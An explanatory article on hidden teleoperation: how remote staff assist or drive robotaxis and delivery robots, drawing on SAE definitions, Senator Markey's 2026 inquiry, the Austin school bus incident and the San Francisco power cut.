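# Hidden Teleoperation and the Attribution of Autonomous System Failures

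## Remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving

Robotaxis, delivery robots and humanoid robots often depend on remote operators, who watch camera feeds, respond to the software's requests for help, suggest a way around an obstacle or, in some systems, take over the steering. Companies differ in how much of this help they allow and how much they disclose. Undisclosed help of this kind is hidden teleoperation. It prevents outsiders from telling how much of a machine's performance comes from its software and how much from its operators, and after an accident it may lead investigators to look for the cause in the wrong place.

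Most of the vocabulary for the subject comes from road vehicles, particularly from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote with the standards body ISO. The document is voluntary, but accident investigators and drafters of regulations cite it.

### The driving task and who performs it

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to leave. SAE International divides the task into operational effort, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane, and tactical effort, such as deciding whether and when to overtake. Remote operators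 mostly handle the tactical part.

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform this entire task for a sustained period. SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over immediately when necessary. At Level 4, an ADS performs the entire driving task, but only under the conditions its makers built it for, such as a particular city district, and nobody has to be ready to take over.

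A Level 4 system must also perform the fallback, the response to a failure or to a departure from those conditions. It does this by bringing the vehicle to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition, for example by switching on the hazard lights, pulling over to the shoulder and parking. If the design relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, the system is Level 3.

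A Level 4 car doesn't have to finish its trip unaided. It still meets the definition if it stops safely and then waits for someone to tell it how to go on. Manufacturers also assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 4 label therefore doesn't indicate how often a car receives help. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because, in common use, it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions.

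### From watching to steering

SAE International recognises two forms of remote help, remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to perform the whole driving task. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time, with authority to overrule the ADS. The usual word for direct control of any machine at a distance is "teleoperation", but SAE International avoids it because writers use it inconsistently.

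A remote operator's influence can vary by finer degrees than these two terms suggest. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped on a narrow two-way street behind a double-parked delivery truck and can only get past by crossing the centre line. The remote operator's options depend on the system. Remote operators can give Aurora's driverless trucks information and advice, for example, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of several company replies to an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey.

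In **remote monitoring**, the operator sees the truck through the car's cameras and does nothing. The software decides to wait and holds the brakes. Waymo, by contrast, told the senator that its agents respond to requests from the software and do not continuously follow a car or group of cars.

A remote operator can assist by answering a question. For example, the software might send a prompt asking whether a truck is parked, and the operator clicks "yes". The software then chooses a path past the truck, waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers. The operator's answer still determines what the car does, because after a "no" it would keep waiting as if in a queue. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives a real example in which the agent confirms which lane is closed off by an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site.

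**Choosing or drawing a path.** The operator approves a route that the software has proposed, or draws a new one around the truck. The operator therefore decides that the car should pass and roughly where it should go. The software controls when the car sets off, moves it, and may refuse to proceed. In an example from Motional, another robotaxi developer, a stuck vehicle blocks a car's way through an intersection. An operator draws a path around the vehicle, and the car follows it. Motional describes the car as fully autonomous throughout.

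**Commanding a stop or a slow nudge.** The operator tells the car to stay where it is, or to back up a short distance so that the truck can pull out. The operator decides whether, when and in which direction the car moves, and the software carries out the move within limits the company has set. Tesla's reply lists a short, low-speed nudge forward or backward among its operators' commands. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

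In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes the car around the truck by video link. The operator decides how the car moves, and the onboard computer passes the commands to the wheels. Tesla allows this as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Any delay in the connection delays the operator's control of the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous.

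### Where assistance becomes driving

Hardly anyone disputes the case of remote driving. The disagreement is about remote assistance, where a person provides answers or suggests paths. The software still steers, but the person may have decided what the vehicle does.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car prompted remote assistance to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, but hit nobody.

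SAE International lists recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and the prompt in Austin was a request to do this. It also gives deciding whether to overtake as an example of tactical driving, and an operator makes that decision when sending a car around a truck. Yet its examples of remote assistance include a person who identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, and another who supplies a new path around road works. In both, SAE International treats the ADS as performing the complete driving task. The definitions can therefore conflict over whether the same act is part of that task.

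In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman builds on the first reading, arguing that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has completed part of the driving task and is to that extent a driver. He gives little weight to Waymo's reply that the agent's information is only one more input, because the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also only one input to a computer. He adds that the car could arguably be classed as Level 2 during the few tens of seconds when it seeks help.

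That last step is the weakest, though his point about classification does not depend on it. A Level 2 driver supervises the system throughout and can take over the whole driving task at any moment, whereas an agent who answers a prompt and has no means of steering does neither.

The companies argue that remote assistance is not remote driving because the software can refuse the advice. The industry's own guidance, AVSC (2023), defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle, and the title of Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states the same position. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, a newsletter article on the Senate hearing that raised the issue, Miller (2026) rejects the idea that Waymo had admitted to something shameful and wants people to talk about a partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal.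 SAE International's text also offers the companies some support, since it does not count a police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign as a remote driver, even though an ADS may act on the announcement.

The value of the car's power to refuse depends on what the operator has sent. The car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, and Waymo's reply describes a case where the software delayed taking the route because a cyclist was about to enter it. An answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the software sends the question when its own answer is uncertain. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, and the operator's answer set it moving again. A wrong answer can matter only if the car uses it, and Waymo states that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent responds.

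The British Standards Institution (BSI) now draws the line elsewhere. Its 2022 definition of remote driving largely followed SAE International's, but BSI (2023) replaced it with one adapted from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Under the new definition, a person who watches the road remotely, ready to make an immediate and safety-critical intervention, is already driving, even with their hands off the controls. An operator who only watched the double-parked truck could therefore count as a remote driver if the job was to prevent a collision. The closest parallel in SAE International's scheme is a Level 2 parking feature, where the owner stands outside the car, holds down a button on the key fob and releases it if, for example, a dog runs into the car's path. The owner counts as a remote driver because watching for hazards completes the driving task, although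 the car does the steering.

European Union rules add another category, the "remote intervention operator", who may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator from outside the vehicle but shall not drive it, as quoted by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption in June 2026 of the first global regulations for automated driving, whose drafting raised similar problems with terminology. According to a submission summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the UN text used "remote" 19 times but defined only "remote termination". A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace a passage acknowledging that the working group had not agreed on definitions. The new wording covers cases where the ADS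 needs support for tactical functions while still performing the entire driving task. Tactical functions are part of that task, so the wording restates the disagreement more than it resolves it.

### Hidden from whom

Hidden teleoperation is remote help whose existence, kind or frequency a company withholds from customers, the public, regulators or the record of an incident. The term includes undisclosed advice, such as a remote worker's "yes" about the truck, as well as steering. A company can disclose its remote help to one of these audiences and not to another, so calling that help hidden makes little sense without saying from whom.

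A passenger who sees the wheel turn cannot tell whether a remote worker drew the car's path. Koopman quotes a line from Waymo's help pages in which the company states that it does not operate its cars remotely and that the car is responsible for its own driving at all times. This is consistent with Waymo's account of remote driving, but a passenger who read only that line would not learn that remote assistance exists.

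The public now has more information about remote assistance than it once did. Waymo described its system in 2024, and Aurora states that it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019. But all seven companies in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often they use it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility called such figures confidential and warned that they are not comparable between companies without a common standard. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests reveals little about performance when most requests need no answer. Both are fair objections to a poorly defined count, but the senator had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, and that figure would have met Waymo's objection.

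A footnote in the letter that Senator Edward J. Markey's office sent to companies cites a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator described intervening around 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements, occasions on which the automated system stopped driving, in more than 600,000 miles. Much of the remote help may have gone unreported, or the two figures may count different things. According to the footnote, the explanation is unclear.

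The record of a particular event may also omit remote help, regardless of what the company has disclosed elsewhere. In Austin, investigators obtained the prompt sent to the remote agent, the agent's answer and the agent's location. With only video from the street, they would have seen software driving past a school bus for no apparent reason. International practice does not yet guarantee such detail. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an amendment to the UN guidance, accepted in modified form, under which the guidance does not address reporting that a system needed remote interaction to get through a situation.

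### Three questions about control

After an accident, people tend to ask who was in control. This question combines three others: who moved the machine, whose error caused the outcome, and who is legally responsible. SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it.

Suppose a remote operator draws a path around a double-parked truck, and the car pulls out and hits a cyclist coming the other way. Investigators can confirm from the vehicle's log that the software moved the car, but it is harder to determine what error caused the crash. The operator may have overlooked the cyclist, the software may have failed to reject an unsafe path, or the company may have given its staff a poor view of the street. More than one of these may be true. Legal responsibility is a separate question, since the law may hold a company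 liable for what its car does even if no employee made a mistake.

The Austin case also raises separate questions about what moved the car, what caused the failure, and who was legally the driver. The software moved the car. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and the answer is not the only candidate. The software is another, because it could not determine on its own whether the bus had its signals on, and a month earlier Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on, but that requirement leaves open who the driver of an empty car is. Waymo's assurance that its software remains in control of the driving establishes, at most, what moved the car.

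## How robotaxi companies use remote staff

Most contact between a robotaxi and a remote operator starts with a request from the car's software. The fullest accounts of these exchanges come from Waymo's 2024 description of its system and the letters the seven companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026.

### From request to reply

The reasons for requesting remote help differ between companies. Aurora cites an unusual road closure as an example, and Motional cites odd traffic controls at a pick-up point. May Mobility's software requests approval for manoeuvres outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Tesla passengers can also call for help. According to Waymo's letter, its cars contact an agent in ambiguous situations even when the ADS could confidently proceed. Some of the Waymo cars' requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether a car is clean.

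Waymo's system matches each request for help with a free agent certified for that type of task. Tesla's operators watch a queue and connect only to the cars that company software assigns them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a role closer to supervision, in which remote staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only after the automated driving system requests it.

A Waymo agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. Zoox's staff also see the ADS's planned next move. This could affect their advice, because an agent who knows the plan can object to it, while one who sees only a question may answer correctly without knowing what the car will do with the answer. Motional's agents receive feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but no video or audio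 from the cabin.

The simplest prompts are questions, like the one about the school bus in Austin. In harder cases, a Waymo agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a blocked, narrow street has to make way for a truck. The software normally keeps the car off private driveways, but the agent's guidance helps it make more room than it would have alone. Such guidance does more than supply a missing fact, because it takes the car beyond its usual limits.

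While a request is open, the ADS keeps driving or holds the car still, and it continues to process its sensor data. Waymo says requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggested route, and Waymo tests its software's ability to refuse unsafe paths before every release. No company told the senator what share of suggestions its software refuses, so outsiders can't judge whether refusals are routine or very rare.

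The companies also record these exchanges. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and it links each session to the specialist's user ID. May Mobility writes its agents' proposals into the vehicle's log and records their screens, but once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data that was streamed to the agent. Waymo stores its agents' actions in proprietary databases. Investigators therefore depend on the company for evidence of what an agent saw and did.

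### When nobody answers

Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox told the senator that their vehicles can reach a safe state without remote help. Interiano, writing for Aurora, says a missing reply should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If Motional's agents cannot resolve a problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

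The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey draws the opposite conclusion from the same design. It argues that a car relies on its remote staff if it stops operating when it cannot reach them, and that the companies are also assuming the car can always get off the road alone. This is a weak objection to the Level 4 label, since a Level 4 car may stop safely and wait. The argument applies better to the service, which cannot continue through some situations without human help.

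Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the companies' claim that remote assistants have no role in safety because they aren't driving. He calls the safety case for these interactions fundamentally broken, and sees the industry's account as a way to avoid responsibility for removing safety drivers too early. A car can pull over if no answer arrives, but that doesn't help when its software accepts a wrong answer, as it did in Austin.

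### What the companies told the senator

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent his letters on February 3, 2026. Each contained 14 questions, eleven about the company's remote assistance operation and three about past incidents, training and internal policies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some of the company's remote staff worked overseas. On March 31, Markey published the replies and a report on them. He also asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

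Aurora answered the questions in order, though several only in general terms. Nuro sent three pages of narrative and argued that publishing more could create security vulnerabilities or reveal confidential information. Tesla skipped the questions on frequency, latency, past incidents and internal policies, and said at the end of its letter that some answers would reveal trade secrets.

None of the seven companies said how often its vehicles request remote help, but two described changes over time. Waymo wrote that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by the time of its letter. These figures are shares, so the total number of interactions could have fallen, stayed level or risen.

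The companies were more open about where their remote staff work and what those staff are allowed to do. The table combines information from the companies' letters with the latency figures, some of which they gave to the senator's staff in later correspondence.

| Company | Where remote staff work | May staff drive the vehicle? | Latency reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | None |
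| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from vehicle to agent; 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms one way |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | No | Median one way: 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

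About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and no other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. Markey warned in his letter that hostile actors might physically seize a foreign centre, and that foreign law might govern the data handled there. In response to security concerns in general, Waymo says that the ADS can reject unsafe guidance and that agents use company-managed devices with encrypted connections.

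The senator also objects to the driving licences. All remote staff at the other six companies hold US licences, except a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, a clean driving record, upper-intermediate English and training in the road rules of the places they serve. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this inadequate because road rules differ between countries. It also asks whether the agent in the Austin school bus case held a US licence. That agent was working in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staffing. The prompt was also about what the cameras showed, so knowledge of traffic law would not have settled it.

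The companies have no common standard for working conditions. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, and measures their performance by correctness and handling time. Agents need to respond quickly when cars are waiting in traffic, but that pressure may also make them look less carefully. The letters don't include error rates that would show how the companies balance speed and care.

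In 2025 an outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and examined whether the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed it follows industry best practice. This gives some support to Waymo's statement that its agents do not drive. It is less useful for judging whether the industry has drawn the line between advice and driving in the right place, because the auditors applied the industry's own definition.

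### What the latency figures measure

Latency usually means the time a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and an operator. The senator had asked more broadly how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a car's request, and how long the car then takes to act on that person's input. The figures that companies supplied mostly cover only the network, leaving out the time a request waits for an agent and the time the agent needs to understand the scene. At Waymo the whole exchange takes seconds, and transmission is a small part of that time.

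The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares the figures with its warning about 300-millisecond delays in remote driving, which is based on a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Markey's February letter had cited the same paper more cautiously, for the finding that such a delay can reduce driving performance. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

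May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 milliseconds and Zoox's of 333 are therefore above a threshold meant for remote driving. Remote staff at those companies do not steer or brake, and a car that avoids collisions on its own doesn't need an answer within a fraction of a second. Tesla's remote staff do sometimes steer and brake, so the warning applies most clearly to Tesla, which supplied no latency figure. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

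Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about distance. Waymo argues that a signal's route through the network matters much more than geographic distance, noting that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The office replies that latency to the overseas centres is two-thirds higher. Both statements are accurate, but the extra 100 milliseconds matters little when an agent takes several seconds to answer, because the scene can change far more in those seconds. The main safeguard is the car's own check before it moves, which is equally necessary whether the agent is in the US or overseas.

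### Remote driving at Tesla and the nudge at Waymo

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. Besides guiding and nudging a car, its operators can unlock the doors, reboot a system or change the destination. Tesla states in one part of its letter that operators can take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct input must begin from a standstill. The ADS has to grant access, and the software first checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle. Tesla has this function so that staff can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency services or a company employee to reach it.

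Waymo's letter states that no human has ever remotely performed the driving task in one of its cars and that nobody can start driving one remotely. Its closest equivalent to remote driving is the 2 mph nudge for cars stopped on fast roads. Only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles collisions and dealings with the police, may use it. Tesla's operators have much more control because they steer the car as it moves. The two companies built these tools for a similar reason. A car that has stopped safely by its own standards may still be in a dangerous place.

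Ruling out remote driving also has a drawback, because someone has to go to a Waymo car when advice cannot get it moving. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. According to Waymo's figures, reported in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then spent nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, switching off the automated system and driving the car into a parking garage. Waymo put the whole episode at under three minutes. A remote driver might have moved the car sooner, or might have taken just as long to connect and work out what was happening.

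Security is one argument against remote driving. Interiano argues that because Aurora built its trucks without any remote access to steering, brakes or accelerator, an outside attacker cannot take over those controls either. Tesla does allow remote access, and relies on encrypted connections, hardware-based authentication of its operators and the limits on speed and acceleration to protect it.

The senator's inquiry did not include Chinese operators. In its letter, Waymo contrasts its own practice with that of "other U.S. and Chinese companies", which implies that some of them use remote driving. Waymo gives no figures.

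### Seventy agents, three thousand cars

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. That is roughly 43 cars for each agent, but the true ratio at any moment may be quite different because some of the cars are charging or parked and the 70 agents include the Event Response Team. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but about 70 is the number on duty at once, and a service that runs day and night needs more employees than that.

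Waymo treats its exact ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Its representatives also declined to give the ratio at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, according to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo told the senator that staffing doesn't have to grow as fast as mileage because requests per mile are falling.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had been more forthcoming in 2023. A press report that autumn stated that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Chief executive Kyle Vogt responded on the forum Hacker News that the figure referred to how often cars opened a remote session. In comments quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban settings. He considered this low enough that reducing it much further would bring little financial benefit.

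Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), a repost of a CNBC report, describes how Cruise's software often opened a remote assistance session before it was certain that it would need help. The car resolved many of these before a person looked. Other sessions were confirmations that took seconds, while a few took longer and involved guiding the car through a tricky situation. A spokesperson said there was one session every four to five miles. Gizmodo reported that Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

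These numbers remain unusual because they include a rate per mile, a share of time and a staffing ratio for the same fleet. They don't measure how often an agent's answer changed what a car did. Comparing them with Waymo's 43 cars per agent would also be unfair, since the two companies operated years apart and may have counted cars and staff differently.

Cruise was already in crisis when it released them. A collision with a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 had led California to suspend its permits. The company grounded its whole fleet and Vogt resigned that November, as Fortune (2023) reported. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* traces the company's end to the collision and the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and merged Cruise's technical team with its own. It cited the time and money needed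 to expand and the growing competition, but not the cost of remote assistance, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

### The San Francisco power cut

Staffing that is adequate on ordinary days can fall short when one event causes many cars to ask for help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and the resulting backlog added to congestion.

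Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The first signals failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 pm Waymo began to call some back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and agents took longer to reply. Cars that had requested confirmation waited for it, some of them at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

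The companies' letters describe vehicles that pull over when they lose contact with remote staff. These cars appear to have had contact but no answer, and their software kept them stopped until an agent responded to a seemingly minor request for a confirmation check.

Waymo reported in its filing 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, among 829 cars that operated there at some point. KQED and SFCTA both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. Waymo notes that the total may include stops caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour rather than by dark traffic lights.

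More than 96% of the stops ended, in Waymo's words, with the vehicles "driving fully autonomously". That includes cars that moved off because traffic had cleared or because an agent had approved the move. Waymo argues that nobody can be certain whether a car needed the help it received without an expert review of each stop. The filing therefore doesn't show how many of the stops a person resolved.

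Waymo initially claimed that its data on stoppages was confidential. At a conference before the commission on January 9, 2026, its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the count but reserved the right to withhold such data in its quarterly reports.

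SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cases in which its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved a car, and two in which first responders had moved one. A deputy fire chief said that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters reach them by phone.

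Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The slow suspension of service supports his view, as does a comparison with Zoox, which told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. But the rule that made the cars wait for confirmation was part of the software's design, and Waymo has since changed it, so the cars' behaviour is also part of the explanation. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) adds that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so an agent who handles each car separately may release one that has nowhere to go.

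Koopman also argued that regulators should now demand proof that the companies could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could well be harder to handle than the power cut because it might damage roads and communications while also causing a surge in requests.

Waymo responded partly by reducing how often its cars need human help. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and it can now mark a region as blacked out to give the cars there more context. In a widespread outage, cars that encounter dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*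 (2026). How often a fleet asks for help therefore depends partly on how cautious the company makes its software, as well as on what the software can do.

Waymo also set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about failed signals, and told the city it had improved its staffing for major incidents. At the March hearing, its representatives could not say how many people it had added. They also rejected a suggestion that the location of its agents had affected the response. AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, gave operators until July 1, 2026 to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

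## Delivery robots and humanoid robots controlled by people

Six of the seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry forbid their remote staff to drive. By contrast, some companies that run delivery robots on pavements started with people steering them remotely. These robots are much lighter and slower than cars, so a wrong command usually does less harm. Remote control also let companies sell deliveries before their software could handle a street without help.

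An operator can drive such a robot continuously, give it new waypoints every few seconds, or leave it alone until it needs help. Several companies say they need less human work per delivery than they used to, but few publish figures that outsiders could check.

### Pilots, waypoints and supervisors

Coco, which launched in Los Angeles in 2020, began with people driving its robots continuously. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without any major deployments. Coco chose to build a piloted service and use its growing fleet to train an autopilot. Piloting takes a lot of labour because each person can steer only one robot at a time. In an interview quoted in Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, Coco's management said it wanted one operator to manage several at once.

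By April 2025 the pilots' role seems to have narrowed. Buntz (2025), in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*, described pilots who monitored camera feeds and took control in unpredictable places such as busy intersections. Coco Robotics was less specific in *We're Building the City of the Future*, where Rash's undated biography called the robots "human-piloted".

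In February 2026 the company launched a new model, Coco 2, which it presented as the shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy" (Coco Robotics, 2026). According to Jones (2026), the robot no longer relies on remote drivers and can travel on roads and in bike lanes at up to 13 mph. Coco did not say in either source how often the robot needs human help or who gets a stuck robot moving again. The announcement was about a new model, so it did not establish that the older robots had stopped using pilots.

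Kiwi, later Kiwibot, delivered food on US university campuses with robots that followed waypoints. A remote operator marked a point on the ground ahead, and the robot steered itself there while avoiding pedestrians. According to a press report quoted in Smart People I Know's *Mechanical Kiwis, or how the Kiwi's food delivery bots are only semi-autonomous* (2019), a person monitored each robot and set waypoints every five seconds on average. Kiwi had tried full autonomy and found that it worked most of the time, which was not good enough for a commercial service.

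The use of human operators was public. NVIDIA, whose processors the robots used, wrote that the operators worked in Colombia, that each was responsible for three robots, and that they responded with a latency of "just five seconds". A robot moving at walking pace covers about seven metres in that time, which would make direct steering unworkable. Setting waypoints can work despite the delay because the software handles whatever happens between them. If both descriptions applied at the same time, an operator with three robots would have set a waypoint roughly every 1.7 seconds.

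Under SAE International's definitions for road vehicles, setting waypoints, as Kiwi's operators did, would probably count as remote assistance, since the software does the steering. A Coco pilot who takes over at a single crossing would be driving remotely, even though Kiwi's operator may have shaped far more of the trip. The distinction between assistance and driving depends on the kind of help a person gives, so it can't be used to measure how much help a robot received.

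Kiwibot's later account, *Are robots safe for pedestrians?* (2022), is less specific. It still calls the driving system semi-autonomous and mentions remote and on-site support for when a robot needs additional help. That suggests occasional help, but it could also loosely describe operators constantly setting waypoints.

### Supervision by exception

Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 pavement robots at the end of 2025. According to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, supervisors monitor the fleet by video and assist when necessary, for example at intersections or when a robot cannot find its way. One supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. The robots are designed to override a supervisor's command and stop if the command puts them at risk of a collision.

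Serve calls its robots Level 4, meaning that they can operate without humans in the loop "for periods of time" in their intended environments. This definition would allow a person to supervise every crossing, so it is looser than SAE International's, which requires the system to handle its own failures throughout those environments.

Serve also tells investors that it relies on occasional human support, especially for "high consequence safety-critical decisions", because machines that never needed it would take much more time and money to build. But it argues that robots relying primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. These positions are compatible if a person decides when to cross a street and the software can still brake. They also mean that Serve expects people to contribute to safety, which several robotaxi companies are reluctant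 to say about their own remote staff.

Outside vendors, including service centres abroad, do some of Serve's remote piloting. Serve disclosed this in a passage about the risk of supplier disruption, whereas Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines drew questions at a Senate hearing.

According to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, neither Serve's rate of remote assistance nor its ratio of supervisors to robots is public. In December 2026, Serve announced that new navigation software had cut supervisor interventions by a third in its early rollout (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). Without a starting figure, the cut could be from three interventions per delivery to two, or from three per hundred deliveries to two.

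Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery robots in Seoul, has published more figures. After two years of commercial service, its robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their original level, and one operator could supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The last two figures are consistent, since an operator can handle about eight times as many robots if each needs an eighth as many interventions.

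The company could report the same 99.2% even if a person steered the robot across a small road on every one-kilometre trip, because the remaining 0.8% is eight metres, about the width of such a road. According to the headline of Rojas's article, staff steered the Seoul robot through every crosswalk, but the article gives no breakdown of where they intervened.

Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots that make over 125,000 road crossings a day at Level 4 "without active human supervision". DustBot's *How Starship Technologies Built the World's Largest Delivery Robot Fleet*, an undated third-party page, describes robots that request help from a remote operator when they cannot resolve a situation. Both accounts can be true, because Starship's claim rules out a person watching every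 crossing but not a person answering requests. If one crossing in a thousand led to a request, operators would still handle more than 125 requests a day.

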